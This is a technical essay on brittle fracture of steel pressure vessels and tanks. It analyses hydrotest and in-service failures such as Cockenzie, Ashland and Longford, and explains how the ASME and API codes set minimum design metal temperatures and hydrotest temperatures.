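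The drum held 4,100 psi but later broke at 3,980, perhaps because the crack had grown or the steel was colder. By the stress intensity formula, an increase in crack depth of about 6 per cent, or 5 mm, would have made up for the lower pressure. Irvine leaves open whether the pressure cycles extended the crack. On the Master Curve, toughness near 100 MPa√m falls by 3 per cent when the temperature drops by a little over two degrees, and a May morning in Scotland could easily have been that much colder than a June day at the works. But the earlier overloads should have given the crack some protection, so two degrees was probably not enough unless the crack had also grown or torn.

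Whichever explanation is right, at least four tests at full pressure had failed to reveal a crack 90 mm deep. If the insurers had accepted any one of those tests as final, the drum would have gone into service.

### Fractures since the 1960s

TWI's *Robert Jenkins pressure vessel* describes another British case. It gives no date, but the steel conformed to a 1967 specification. The account implies, but does not state, that the vessel broke in a hydrotest. It compares the load on the crack with toughness measured at 12 °C, and recommends better steel as protection against "this type of failure during hydrotest".

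The vessel was 34 m long and made of two sections bolted together. The maker had heat-treated the thicker section after welding but not the thinner one, which broke. The thinner section was 2.7 m in diameter and 28 mm thick. The fracture started beside a manhole's reinforcing plate, at a crack 115 mm long and about half the wall deep, and ran for 4.3 m. At 10 °C the steel absorbed only 8 to 20 J in the rolling direction and 11 to 14 J across it. The investigators found that the stress intensity at the crack was close to the measured toughness, which is enough to explain the fracture.

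Here too, heat treatment would have solved only part of the problem. When investigators heat-treated some of the failed section's welds, the peak residual stresses fell, but toughness at hydrotest temperatures barely improved. The plate was a coarse-grained steel intended for intermediate and high temperatures, and it was tested at a temperature well below that range.

A fracture in the United States shows how a series of reasonable decisions can lead to the same result. Pense (1988), in *Failure Avoidance in Welded Fabrication*, describes a vessel for storing liquefied gas, 28 m long, 3.3 m in diameter and 20.6 mm thick. The fabricator had built several like it without trouble. It had chosen a strong steel so that the walls could be thin, and dropped post-weld heat treatment because buyers no longer asked for it. But its purchasing department still told the steel mill to heat-treat the test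 samples as if the vessels would be treated too. This treatment lowers the strength of the samples, so the mill made the steel stronger, with carbon and manganese near the upper limits and some added vanadium.

The plate that reached the workshop was therefore much stronger than specified, harder to weld and less tough. Its Charpy curve crossed 20 J at about 20 °C, compared with about −10 °C for most earlier batches. Short repair passes on a nozzle weld cooled quickly and left a hydrogen crack. The crew drew the test water from a sump at less than 15 °C, perhaps less than 10 °C. They raised the pressure to 2.79 MPa, slightly above the required 2.58 MPa, and left the vessel under pressure. It reportedly broke overnight, when nobody was there, along much of its length and right across its middle.

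Because the vessel broke after a delay of some hours, on the reported timing it would have passed a test under SLAC's procedure, which holds the pressure for ten minutes. Pense does not explain the delay. The steel may have cooled further after dark, as it did in the thick-walled separator that cracked when its crew resumed a test the next morning, or the crack may have grown slowly under the constant load.

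More recent accidents are less well documented. In November 2007, a new vessel in China ruptured at half its test pressure. In *Pressure Vessel Failure during Hydrotest*, Eun (2008) blames poor material and welding but says no metallurgical report was available, and the role of cold is unknown. SAFTENG's *Brittle Fracture (Catastrophic) Failure during HYDROTEST of Propane Bullet* describes a propane vessel, built in 1994 and in use from 1996, that broke in a hydrotest after an inspection. The top of the vessel struck and killed a worker who was checking flanges for leaks.

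That death qualifies the reassurance in Reynolds (2007), *99 Diseases of Pressure Equipment*, that a fracture in a properly conducted hydrotest usually destroys only the vessel. Reynolds assumes that no air remains inside, and the ASME rules rely on people staying away until the pressure is back at the working level.

### The first high load

API 510, the American Petroleum Institute's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Code* (2006), states that most brittle fractures have occurred on the first application of a high stress, meaning the first hydrotest or other overload. British figures from the 1960s are consistent with this. Theobald cites a survey in which three of 12,700 vessels failed catastrophically before entering service and seven failures occurred during 100,300 vessel-years of operation. The risk was about one in 4,200 per vessel before service and about one in 14,300 per year in service,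 which makes the period before service as dangerous as three to four years of use. The comparison rests on ten failures, and the survey's totals include failures from causes other than cold.

Vessels have broken during the test partly because the first test is the first time their fabrication flaws carry a high load, so the worst vessels fail then. A vessel that survives can fracture in a second test at the same pressure only if something has changed, for instance if a crack has grown, the steel has become more brittle or the water is colder. The danger therefore falls sharply after one successful test, and a late failure such as Cockenzie's needs a special explanation. So does the failure of the propane vessel, which had already been in use.

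Temperature also contributes. A boiler drum or chemical reactor operates hot, and it may be at its coldest under high pressure during the hydrotest, when it holds whatever water the site has available. The test then combines the highest stress in the vessel's life with its lowest toughness. If the builder has not heat-treated the welds, their residual stresses are also at their greatest, because no earlier overload has relaxed them.

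Repairs add to the risk. The fractures started from flaws at filled or repaired welds in both Fawley tanks, at a replaced nozzle at Cockenzie, and at a repair pass on the liquefied gas vessel. Pense points out that a welder repairing a finished vessel works on a stiff structure that is hard to preheat and often hard to inspect. Repairs are also a common reason for another hydrotest. That test puts the first high load on the new weld, and the toughness of the old steel around it may be unknown.

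These risks were known by 2007, yet Reynolds still ranked hydrotesting among the most likely occasions for brittle fracture. The reasons given are mostly organisational. Crews do not warm the water, they test in cold weather, they do too little inspection for flaws beforehand, and the people who decide on the test often do not know about the risk. Reynolds recalls one fracture that began at an almost undetectable flaw beside a new manhole reinforcement, where the sharp edge of the weld caused most of the extra stress. Inspection alone was unlikely to have prevented it, but either warmer water or grinding the weld to a smoother shape probably would have.

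### A defect exposed or a usable vessel destroyed?

Pense calls the fracture of the liquefied gas vessel a "good" failure, since it happened at the last check before delivery and injured nobody. Thomson goes further about Cockenzie and argues that the drum would otherwise have entered service and exploded there, full of steam. Against this, a cold test can break a vessel that would never have been cold under pressure again. The conditions at fracture help to distinguish the cases:

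| Vessel | Temperature in the test | Temperature in use | Load at fracture divided by full working load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawley crude oil tank | 4 °C | That of the oil and the weather | About 1.06 |
| Ammonia converter | Below 10 °C | 120 °C (design) | 0.97 |
| Cockenzie drum | 8 °C | 390 °C (design) | 1.43 |
| Liquefied gas vessel | Below 15 °C | Probably that of the weather | 1.6 |

Pense's judgement is sound for the gas vessel. The vessel had brittle steel and a crack at a nozzle, and it was to stand in storage, presumably through winters colder than the test water. The test was therefore not unreasonably severe, even though its pressure was well above the working pressure. Several more vessels from the same batch of steel were under construction. Because of the fracture, the fabricator inspected their nozzles, heat-treated the shells before testing, and arranged to measure the toughness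 of each shell and warm the water where necessary.

It is harder to say whether the Fawley tanks would have survived in service. Stored oil is often warmer than winter air, which would have made brittle fracture less likely. But the first tank broke at a load only slightly above that of a full tank of crude, and it had already cracked once during the same test, so it had little margin against failure in service.

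The Cockenzie drum is the hardest to judge. The simple formula used earlier, with a wall stress of 162 MPa, gives a stress intensity at the crack of about 96 MPa√m at fracture. At the design pressure it would have been about 67 MPa√m, in steel at 390 °C, far above its transition. These figures are rough because they leave out the extra stress around the nozzle, but they give no reason to expect a fast fracture in steady operation. The drum could still have failed during a cold start, or after repeated heating and cooling had driven the crack through the remaining 5 cm of wall. Thomson's conclusion is therefore plausible but too certain. The test did expose a real defect, though only because the morning was cold, and no responsible owner would have used the drum with a crack of that size.

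The ammonia converter provides the strongest evidence that a test destroyed a usable vessel. It broke below its design pressure, so the test's overpressure played no part, and its steel would have been much tougher at 120 °C than at 10 °C. Its cracks were small and deep in the metal. The converter might well have survived a test in warm water, and might then have worked for years.

But it would have done so with hydrogen cracks beside a weld that was brittle at room temperature, and with a test certificate that mentioned neither. Its safety would have depended on operators warming the steel before raising the pressure at every start-up. If they had pressurised it cold even once, it could have broken at the same 34 MPa while full of gas. Warmer test water keeps a vessel like this one from breaking during the test, but someone must then look for the cracks by other means and set a minimum temperature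 for the vessel under pressure.

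## How have tanks and vessels with a sound record broken in the cold?

A vessel that has survived its first high load can later break under a lower one if the steel around a flaw gets colder. Four failures between 1970 and 1998 show how this can happen to equipment that has run without trouble for months or decades. Of the four accounts, only that of the Ashland tank describes an earlier pressure test, and that test put almost no load on the part that later broke.

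### A change of oil at the Amer power station, 1970

In December 1970 a fuel oil tank 45 m across and 12.5 m high collapsed at the Amer power station in the Netherlands. De Wit puts the stress in its bottom ring at 83 MPa, or 39 per cent of the yield strength, which is lower than in either of the Fawley tanks. The shell was at −7 °C, the same temperature as the air.

Heat from the stored oil normally keeps the steel warmer than the winter air. The British tank standard, BS 2654, relies on this effect in setting the design temperature 10 °C above the lowest daily mean air temperature. But a few months before the collapse, the power station had switched to a waxy oil, and wax settled on the inside of the shell and insulated it from the oil. A clean shell would have been at about 3 °C on the same day, going by the standard's 10 °C allowance.

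The new oil also contained thin layers of water, which flashed into steam when they reached the heater at the tank's outlet. De Wit believes that these small explosions jolted the shell. A sudden load raises the stress and gives ferritic steel less time to yield, so it acts much like a further drop in temperature. The account does not show whether cold alone would have broken the tank. The shocks probably contributed to the break, because the calculated stress was only about 10 per cent above 75 MPa, the level below which de Wit considers brittle fracture impossible in such plate.

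De Wit does not say what water test the tank had passed. The stress estimate is based on the design rules in use before 1965, under which the stress in a tank full of water was about 123 MPa. A full water test would therefore have stressed the Amer tank about 1.5 times as much as the oil did when the tank broke. By the screening condition, that test would cover the later load only if the steel at −7 °C kept at least two-thirds of its toughness at the test temperature. Over a drop of 25 or 30 °C, steel in its transition region may keep slightly more or slightly less than that. Even a full water test in mild weather would have left little or no margin for the shocks.

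### The Ashland tank, 1988

On 2 January 1988 an Ashland Petroleum Company tank split from top to bottom at Floreffe, near Pittsburgh. About a million gallons (3.8 million litres) of diesel oil reached the Monongahela River and contaminated the water supplies of many towns downstream. *Investigation into the Ashland Oil Storage Tank Collapse on January 2, 1988* (Gross, Yokel and colleagues, 1988) gives the findings of the federal investigation.

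The tank was built in about 1940 and stood near Cleveland, Ohio, for more than 40 years. In its last service there, it held a thick fuel oil that the operators kept at about 66 °C, and from 1981 the shell had 75 mm of foam insulation. In 1986 a crew cut the tank into plates with torches and took them to Floreffe, where welders put the tank back together.

The American standard for oil tanks, API 650, required a water test to the tank's full working level, 46 ft (14 m). The crew filled the rebuilt tank to only 5 ft (1.5 m), left the water in it for several days and found no leaks. The flaw that broke the tank was about 8 ft (2.4 m) above the floor, so the water never reached it. An independent laboratory had also X-rayed the finished welds at 39 places and rejected 22, but nobody repaired them. The investigators found that these poor welds did not contribute to the fracture. The weld metal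 they could test was tougher than the plate.

The tank went back into service in August 1987, and the oil never rose above 37 ft (11.3 m) until the day of the collapse, 2 January, when the crew filled it to 46 ft. Based on the depth of oil above the flaw, this raised the stress there from roughly 72 MPa to 94 MPa. That morning the air had fallen to −11 °C, the lowest temperature since the rebuilt tank entered service.

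The tank broke at about 5 p.m., when the air was at −3 °C and the oil at 8 °C. Gross and colleagues calculated that the wall near the flaw was at about 0 °C, allowing for a light wind. TWI's *Ashland storage tank* gives 3 °C, which is close to the federal result for still air. The difference hardly matters, because the plate was brittle at both temperatures. In Charpy tests at 40 °F (4 °C), it absorbed about 6 foot-pounds (8 J), but API 650 required 15 foot-pounds (20 J) at the site's design temperature of 5 °F (−15 °C).

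Tests on cracked specimens from the bottom ring show where the steel became tough:

| Temperature | Fracture toughness |
|---|---|
| −7 °C | 51 MPa√m |
| 4 °C | 52 MPa√m |
| 21 °C | 56 MPa√m |
| 41 °C | 191 MPa√m |

The value at 41 °C comes from a single specimen, but the Charpy results also rise steeply above room temperature. In Ohio, the shell held oil at 66 °C behind foam insulation, so the steel was in its tough range. Under the screening condition, carrying a load at 41 °C would show that the same steel was safe at 0 °C only if the earlier stress had been nearly four times the stress at 0 °C. The years of hot storage therefore gave no useful evidence of whether the shell would withstand a winter at Floreffe.

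In its earlier decades in Ohio, the tank held distillates as well as heavier oils, according to TWI, and it may have stood full of cool oil in winter. If so, it had survived similar cold before, and something in the rebuilding must explain why it broke at Floreffe. The accounts do not list its contents and temperatures year by year, so it is unclear whether the tank had ever been that cold while full.

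The flaw was older than the rebuilding. It was 0.74 inches (19 mm) long and 15 mm deep, in plate 22 mm thick. Battelle, the research organisation that Ashland hired, found a carbon-rich layer on the flaw's surface, suggesting that a cutting torch had caused the flaw. The weld metal at the flaw's edge came from the original construction, and TWI concludes that the flaw was in the plate before the tank was first welded together.

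Yet by the usual calculation, this flaw should not have broken the tank. Battelle measured a residual stress of about 103 MPa at a similar joint elsewhere in the shell. Gross and colleagues added the stress from the oil and calculated a stress intensity of 25 MPa√m for the flaw as found, or 34 MPa√m if it had first broken through the wall. Even with the stress at yield and an allowance for plastic deformation, the result was only 45 MPa√m, below the 52 MPa√m toughness of ordinary plate from the tank.

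They therefore looked for more brittle metal near the flaw. Battelle had found a hardened layer there about 1.3 mm deep, a sign that heat from cutting or welding had altered the steel. To estimate the effect, the federal team notched bars of the tank's plate, heated all but one with a welding torch, and bent them all at 4 °C. The heated bars absorbed 12 to 13 J before breaking, and the unheated bar absorbed 29 J. The team concluded that the heated metal had less than half the normal toughness, or under about 27 MPa√m, which would explain the fracture.

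This estimate is probably too low. Toughness varies roughly with the square root of the energy, and the team used such a conversion for its other specimens. On that basis, the heated metal kept about two-thirds of its toughness, or 34 to 35 MPa√m, which is almost exactly the stress intensity for a through-wall flaw. Embrittlement is still the best explanation, but these figures only narrowly support it. The explanation would be stronger if the residual stress was higher at the broken joint than at the joint Battelle measured, which is quite possible.

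Once the crack had left the hardened layer, the surrounding plate could not stop it, and it ran through all six rings of the shell. The bottom ring's nil-ductility temperature was about 16 °C. By Pellini and Puzak's rule, the wall would have needed to be at about 33 °C to stop a crack at half the yield stress.

### A full water test or tougher steel?

De Wit and the federal investigators draw different lessons from Ashland. De Wit stresses the lack of a full water test, which in warmer weather would have relieved stress at the flaw and blunted its tip. For old tanks of doubtful steel, de Wit recommends such a test before service and after every repair, modification or releveling. De Wit also suggests that owners consider insulating the shell and keeping the tank less than three-quarters full in winter.

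Gross and colleagues agree that the crew should have filled the tank with water. They say that a full test might have broken the tank and spared the river, although the sudden collapse of a tank full of water would also have been dangerous. A test in warmer conditions might have caused only a slow leak, or none at all. But they mainly recommend tougher steel. Careful fabrication and repeated inspection can't guarantee that a tank has no flaws, so they want plate that stops a crack after it starts. The tank would then leak instead of collapsing. Gross, Smith and Wright (1989) reach the same conclusion in *Ashland Tank-Collapse Investigation*. For existing tanks with poor steel, the federal report suggests keeping the contents warmer, retiring the tank or adding crack arresters. It does not list a water test as a remedy.

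The disagreement is partly about whether to prevent cracks from starting or to stop them once they are spreading. De Wit argues that steel bought to BS 2654 or API 650 cannot be relied on to stop a fast crack half a metre long, but does not need to. Both standards aim to prevent the crack from starting, and de Wit reports that no tank or vessel built to BS 2654 had suffered a brittle fracture in 30 years.

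The federal report's figures support de Wit on the narrower point. Gross and colleagues cite evidence that plate absorbing less than 20 foot-pounds (27 J) does not stop a running crack, yet they treat API 650's requirement of 15 foot-pounds as enough to stop one. Steel that met the standard would have made the collapse much less likely but would not have guaranteed that a crack ended in a leak.

But a water test would have helped this tank less than de Wit implies. Filling it with water to 46 ft would have raised the stress at the flaw from 94 to 109 MPa. Adding the measured residual stress gives 212 MPa, still below the plate's yield strength of 234 MPa. The metal would have yielded close to the flaw, but the residual stress farther away would have changed little. If the residual stress at the flaw was already near yield, the test would have relieved more of it.

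The water test would also have been only slightly more severe than service, with a total stress, including the measured residual stress, about 7 per cent higher than with oil. At 21 °C the ordinary plate was about 8 per cent tougher than at 0 °C. A test on a mild day could therefore have broken the tank, or the tank could have passed with a flaw almost large enough to break it in January. With the steel at 41 °C, the tank would very probably have passed, but passing would have given almost no assurance about cold service, apart from any lasting benefit from blunting. These comparisons use the toughness of ordinary plate because nobody measured how the hardened metal's toughness changed with temperature.

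For a new tank, the federal recommendation is stronger. Tough steel also protects against flaws that form after the test, while the benefit of a water test may disappear with the next repair. The owner of an existing tank cannot change its steel so easily, so de Wit's limit on winter filling may be the most useful measure. At Floreffe, three-quarters of the shell's height was 36 ft (11 m), about the highest level the tank had already held that autumn. The tank would probably have survived 2 January at that level, though the morning was colder than any before it.

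### Autorefrigeration and the Potchefstroom tank, 1973

A vessel that holds a liquefied gas can become very cold even in warm weather. Ammonia boils at −33 °C at atmospheric pressure, and at 20 °C it stays liquid only under a pressure of about 8.6 bar. If the pressure drops, some of the ammonia boils and takes heat from the remaining liquid and the steel, which is called autorefrigeration. Boiling off less than a fifth of the liquid is enough to cool the rest from 20 °C to −33 °C. Benac and colleagues include liquefied gases and sudden depressurisation among the conditions that may put a vessel at risk of brittle fracture.

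When a whole vessel cools in this way, its pressure falls along with its temperature. The stress from pressure is therefore low when the steel is coldest, although the residual stress in the welds remains. The danger rises if operators restore the pressure before the steel has warmed.

A small leak can produce a worse combination of temperature and pressure. Liquid ammonia that escapes and boils against the wall chills one patch of steel, while the rest of the tank stays warm and the pressure stays high. One kilogram of boiling ammonia can absorb enough heat to cool more than 50 kg of steel from 20 °C to −33 °C. The warmer plate around the cold patch also keeps it from shrinking freely, which adds about 60 MPa of tension if the patch is round and 50 °C colder than the surrounding plate.

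A leak of this kind may have caused an ammonia tank to fail at Potchefstroom, South Africa, in 1973. Benac and colleagues describe a bullet-shaped pressure tank that operated near ambient temperature. It had been repaired by welding near the seam of a dished end, but had not been stress-relieved either at manufacture or after the repairs. While the tank was in service, the dished end began to leak, which apparently chilled the metal. A section about 4 ft (1.2 m) in size then broke out violently.

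The leak's contribution is uncertain. Later tests showed that the steel's transition temperature was above ambient temperature, so the steel was already brittle in normal use, and the welds, which had not been stress-relieved, may have carried stresses close to yield. A growing crack could have broken the tank without any chilling, and the leak might have been the first sign of that crack. But if the crack was already close to its critical size, a small loss of toughness or a little extra tension from chilling would have been enough to break the tank.

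Benac and colleagues mention no hydrotest of this tank, before or after the repairs. A hydrotest at ambient temperature would have been more severe than the tank's ordinary service, because the pressure would have been higher and the steel no tougher. But it would not have reproduced the combination of full working pressure and a patch of steel near −33 °C next to a weld that had not been stress-relieved.

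An ordinary start-up can also expose a vessel to cold. Benac and colleagues describe a vessel that had run for five years when a nozzle developed a 46 cm crack during a cold start. Someone had earlier cut into the nozzle with an electric arc and left the hardened metal in place. The nozzle could tolerate this damage once the vessel was warm, but it was weakest at each cold start.

### The Longford heat exchanger, 1998

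The gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, began production in 1969. On 25 September 1998, heat exchanger GP905 broke there and released 20 to 25 tonnes of flammable liquid and vapour. The cloud caught fire. Two employees, Peter Wilson and John Lowery, died and eight others were injured. Melbourne lost its gas supply for about two weeks.

GP905 was a steel vessel that used hot oil to warm a colder stream of oil. O'Meara (2001), in *Impact of the Esso Verdicts on Engineering Practice*, calls it a "hot service" vessel that nobody expected to become colder than its surroundings. The hot oil normally entered at 230 °C, and the stream it heated left at about 100 °C.

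Weiss, who worked on the technical team of the Royal Commission that investigated the accident, writes in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) that one set of pumps stopped at 8.19 a.m. and that no hot oil was circulating by 8.30. Cold liquid continued to flow through the other side of the exchanger. In the Commission's simulation, quoted in the Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, GP905 reached −20 °C within half an hour of the pumps stopping and −48 °C after an hour, and stayed at that temperature for the rest of the morning.

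These temperatures are calculated because nobody measured them. O'Meara notes that the chart recorder for GP905 was out of order and could not have shown a temperature below zero anyway. The ice on the pipework was enough to show that the vessel was dangerously cold.

The crew had stopped the flow of gas by 11.14 but left exchanger GP905 at a pressure of about 2,800 kPa. A neighbouring exchanger was leaking, and the supervisors restarted the oil pumps to warm it, hoping to stop the leak. Some of the oil entered GP905 at about 12.17, and the vessel broke at about 12.25.

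Although steel gets tougher as it warms, heating broke this brittle vessel because the oil did not warm all of it at once. The shell and the thick plate that held the tubes heated up and expanded while the end section, called the channel, was still cold. This put the weld between the channel and the tube plate in tension, and the weld cracked. The crack grew slowly through the weld, then ran fast through the cold steel of the channel.

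Kenney, Boult and Pitblado, in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2001), quote the Commission's metallurgical findings. The material of GP905 was fully brittle at −50 °C and mostly brittle at −30 °C. Even so, the working pressure alone would not have broken the vessel at −48 °C with the flaws that investigators found. A temperature difference of about 20 °C between its parts would have added enough stress to break it. If the surrounding metal prevents all movement, that difference produces about 50 MPa, which the vessel could probably have carried easily when hot.

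Accounts differ on how hot the returning oil was. Denham, in *Handle with Care*, puts it above 200 °C. But according to Weiss, the supervisors had decided to restart the flow without lighting the oil heater, and the oil had been standing for almost four hours. It was therefore probably well below its normal temperature. The Commission's explanation does not depend on the exact figure, since a difference of 20 °C was enough.

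Neither Weiss nor O'Meara mentions a hydrotest of GP905. An ordinary hydrotest could hardly have covered this failure, since water would freeze long before the vessel reached −48 °C. According to the Commission's findings, even a test with another fluid at that temperature and the working pressure would not have broken the vessel. Such a test would also have left out the stress between hot and cold parts. As far as the accounts show, almost 30 years of hot operation had not put that stress on cold steel either.

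The people near the leaking exchanger also had more than 200 years' combined experience at Longford, but Esso had not taught them that losing the hot oil could make the vessels brittle. An older manual included an instruction to shut off the upstream flow if the oil stopped, which would have prevented the accident. Weiss points out that the manual did not include a reason, and the instruction disappeared when Esso standardised its procedures.

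A few people recognised some of the danger. The judge who sentenced Esso said that only one man had known of it, a Navy-trained maintenance fitter who left the area just before the explosion. But the Victorian Coroner records that Mike Shepard, a production coordinator, realised an impact could cause a brittle fracture if the vessel got too cold. Shepard was trying to limit the flow of oil through GP905 when it broke. Even workers who knew that cold steel can shatter needed a clear instruction to keep warm oil out and release the pressure.

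### How the cold reached each vessel

In all four cases the recorded earlier loading did not include the combination of cold and stress that was present when the vessel broke:

| Vessel | Earlier loading on record | Source of the cold | Metal temperature at fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amer tank | Service with a different oil; no water test described | Winter air, after wax insulated the shell | −7 °C |
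| Ashland tank | Hot storage in Ohio; 1.5 m of water and up to 11.3 m of oil at Floreffe | Winter air | About 0 °C |
| Potchefstroom tank | Service near the temperature of its surroundings; no test described | Possibly a leak of ammonia | Unknown |
| Longford exchanger | Service at about 100 °C; no test described | Loss of hot oil while cold liquid flowed | About −48 °C before warming began |

Years of service are evidence of how steel performs in the cold only if it was cold and under load during those years. Ashland's decades in Ohio and Longford's decades of hot running were therefore much weaker evidence than they seemed. The rebuilt Ashland tank had only about four months of relevant experience, at lower oil levels and in milder weather.

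At three of the sites, a visible change gave the owner a reason to check again. Amer had a new oil, Ashland had moved and rewelded its tank, and the Potchefstroom tank had been through weld repairs. At Longford the danger had existed since the plant opened, because the flow of hot oil could have stopped on any day. Finding that danger required asking what would happen to each vessel if a flow failed. Engineers do this systematically in a hazard and operability study, but O'Meara reports that Esso had never carried one out on that part of the plant.

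## How do the codes set the lowest metal temperature and the test temperature?

At Longford, nobody had worked out how cold the exchanger's steel could become. Modern vessel codes require the designer to do this before construction and to choose the steel accordingly. In Section VIII, Division 1 of the ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, the American code for new vessels, the result is the minimum design metal temperature (MDMT), which is shown on the nameplate. Prueter defines it as the lowest permissible metal temperature at the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure. A vessel may be colder than its MDMT only at a lower pressure.

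### The −20 °F rule and the change of 1987

Before 1987, according to Benac and colleagues, Division 1 required impact tests for carbon steel vessels only if they would run below −20 °F (−29 °C). This limit did not depend on wall thickness or the grain of the steel. It was also too low for much ordinary plate. The wartime ship plates in which fractures had started had transition temperatures at least 50 °C above the limit.

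In 1987, after brittle fractures had caused concern across the industry, ASME replaced the single limit with a chart in paragraph UCS-66. Sims (2006), in *Brittle Fracture Assesment Using Part 3 of Api Rp-579*, describes the change as requiring impact tests more widely, with exemptions based on experience, but ASME's *Impact Testing Exemption Curves for Low Temperature Operation of Pressure Piping* (2009) traces the exemptions to fracture mechanics. The two accounts are probably compatible, since the shape of each curve could be calculated and steels then assigned to it based on experience.

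The chart plots temperature against thickness, with four curves, A to D, each for a group of steels. All four rise with thickness because thick plate is more prone to cleavage. The designer finds the point for the intended temperature and thickness. If it lies on or above the curve for that steel, the code requires no impact test. If it lies below, the steel must pass one. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022), which compares successive versions of the ASME code, reproduces this rule.

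Hexagon's *UCS-66 Curve*, a help page for vessel design software, lists the steels on each curve as they stood in the 2011 addenda. Some of the entries depend on whether the mill has normalised the plate, which means heating it and letting it cool in air to refine the grain. SA-516, a common plate for pressure vessels, appears on three of the four curves:

| Curve | Examples | Approximate limit for steel 1 in (25 mm) thick |
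|---|---|---|
| A | Carbon and low-alloy plate, shapes and bars not listed elsewhere | 68 °F (20 °C) |
| B | SA-516 Grade 70, not normalised; most pipe, fittings and forgings | 30 °F (−1 °C) |
| C | SA-516 Grades 55 and 60, not normalised | −3 °F (−19 °C) |
| D | SA-516, normalised | −30 °F (−34 °C) |

Under the old rule, one-inch plate of any of these steels could be used down to −20 °F without an impact test. The 1987 change raised that limit by almost 90 °F (49 °C) for curve A plate and lowered it slightly for curve D plate. A vessel made of one-inch curve A plate now needs an impact test even for use in a cool room.

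A steel that falls below its curve can still qualify by a Charpy test at the MDMT or colder. The energy it must absorb depends on its strength and thickness. For steels with a specified tensile strength of 95,000 psi (655 MPa) or more, the code instead bases acceptance on how far the test bar spreads opposite the notch as it breaks. Most of these requirements don't apply to metals without a sharp transition. For example, Division 1 adds no toughness requirement for wrought aluminium alloys down to −452 °F (−269 °C).

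Prueter points out that most pressure equipment now in service never had a formal brittle fracture assessment during design, because it predates the change or its designers relied on the old limit. Owners of such vessels can use separate methods to work out a limit afterwards.

### One plate, step by step

*Reduction in MDMT Without Impact Testing* (2011), a discussion on an engineering forum, illustrates the rule with a curve B plate, such as non-normalised SA-516 Grade 70. The plate has a nominal thickness of 1 in, but the pressure requires only 0.75 in. Its basic limit from curve B is about 30 °F (−1 °C).

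The designer may then lower this figure in two ways. The first is a credit for low stress. The plate is thicker than necessary, so with a fully efficient weld and no corrosion allowance, it carries 0.75 of the stress the code permits. A second chart, UCS-66.1, converts this ratio into a reduction of about 25 °F (14 °C). *Shell/Tube* (2025), a manual for design software, describes the credit as compensation for excess thickness and says the pressure used in the calculation must include the weight of the liquid inside.

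The second credit is for post-weld heat treatment that the code did not require. Under paragraph UCS-68(c), this credit lowers the limit for ordinary carbon steel by a flat 30 °F (17 °C).

| Step | Limit after the step |
|---|---|
| Curve B, 1 in thick | 30 °F (−1 °C) |
| Credit for low stress, ratio 0.75 | 5 °F (−15 °C) |
| Credit for voluntary heat treatment | −25 °F (−32 °C) |
| Value the maker might stamp on the nameplate | −20 °F (−29 °C) |

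The designer repeats the calculation for every part under pressure, and the warmest limit applies to the whole vessel. The maker can stamp a minimum temperature warmer than the calculated limit, as here, but not a colder one.

The two credits bring the plate to the limit that the pre-1987 code would have given it automatically, but both can be lost. The low-stress credit is lost if corrosion removes the spare quarter-inch, and the heat-treatment credit is lost wherever a weld repair is made without heat treatment. Normalised plate would have been a more durable choice because, without either credit, it starts at about −30 °F on curve D, which is lower than both credits together can bring the curve B plate.

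The code sometimes requires an impact test of the welding procedure as well as of the plate, which raises the question of whether the credits count when deciding if the procedure needs a test. *fig ucs 66 ucs 66b mdmt impact testing* (2017), a post on a welding blog, discusses a vessel with −30 °F on its nameplate and −20 °F before the credits. The post concludes that the designer may use the −20 °F figure, so in this case the procedure needs no test. It says this is not a loophole because the steels concerned are tougher than average. That reasoning holds for the plate but only partly for the weld, because extra thickness lowers the stress from pressure but does not remove the residual stress in a joint that has not been heat-treated.

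### Very cold vessels at low pressure

The temperature reduction allowed for low stress grows quickly as the pressure falls, which is how the code deals with autorefrigeration. *UCS 66 (b) Impact test exemption*, another forum discussion, quotes the rule for extreme cold, which requires no impact test between −55 and −155 °F (−48 and −105 °C) if the stress is at most 0.35 of the permitted value.

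In *how to detremine the adjusted mdmt for auto refrigeration condition*, an engineer posting as jtseng123 describes carbon steel equipment that can cool to −150 °F (−101 °C) as its pressure drops to zero. One vessel has a wall of normalised SA-516 Grade 70, 2.25 in (57 mm) thick, with a basic limit of 0 °F. The credit of 140 °F lowers that limit to −140 °F, which is still 10 °F above the lowest temperature the equipment can reach. The mill had also tested this plate at −49 °F, and the engineer asks whether the calculation may start from there. That would bring the adjusted limit below −150 °F.

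The 0.35 threshold leaves less margin than it might seem. The *Pressure Vessel Inspection Code*, API 510, attributes a number of brittle failures to cold steel at pressures above 20 per cent of the required test pressure. With a test factor of 1.3 or 1.5, that is 26 or 30 per cent of the working pressure. In the Oak Ridge vessel V-8, a crack ran at 0.4 times the design pressure. The experimenters had made that crack very deep, so the result is weak evidence about sound vessels, but it shows why low pressure alone gives little protection to a cracked weld that has had no heat treatment.

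### How warm the test has to be

In paragraph UG-99(h), ASME recommends keeping the metal at least 30 °F (17 °C) above the MDMT during a hydrotest. *Hydrotest Temperature As Per UG-99(h)* (2014), a forum discussion, gives two examples. If the MDMT is −10 °C, the metal should be at least 7 °C, so water at 20 °C is warm enough. If the MDMT is 16 °C, the metal should be at least 33 °C, so the crew has to heat the water.

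API 510 covers vessels already in use. Its 2006 edition recommends the same 30 °F margin for walls more than 2 in (50 mm) thick, but only 10 °F (6 °C) for thinner ones. The larger margin suits thick walls because they are more prone to cleavage and slower to warm. The test need not be warmer than 120 °F (50 °C) unless there is evidence that the steel is unusually brittle.

API has revised the code several times since. The eleventh edition includes corrections up to June 2025, and according to API's catalogue entry, a newer edition exists. A committee draft of the twelfth edition (API, 2024) keeps both margins, measured from the MDMT or from the minimum allowable temperature, the equivalent limit for an existing vessel. The draft also calls for special care with parts whose thickness or shape restricts yielding.

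Applied to three of the plates above, the margins give:

| Plate | MDMT | Lowest test temperature, ASME | Lowest test temperature, API 510 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in, curve A, no credits | 68 °F (20 °C) | 98 °F (37 °C) | 78 °F (26 °C) |
| 2.25 in, normalised SA-516 | 0 °F (−18 °C) | 30 °F (−1 °C) | 30 °F (−1 °C) |
| 1 in, curve B, both credits | −20 °F (−29 °C) | 10 °F (−12 °C) | −10 °F (−23 °C) |

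Only the first plate needs warm water, because any liquid water satisfies both rules for the other two. The margins therefore protect vessels of poor or untested steel, provided the MDMT is right.

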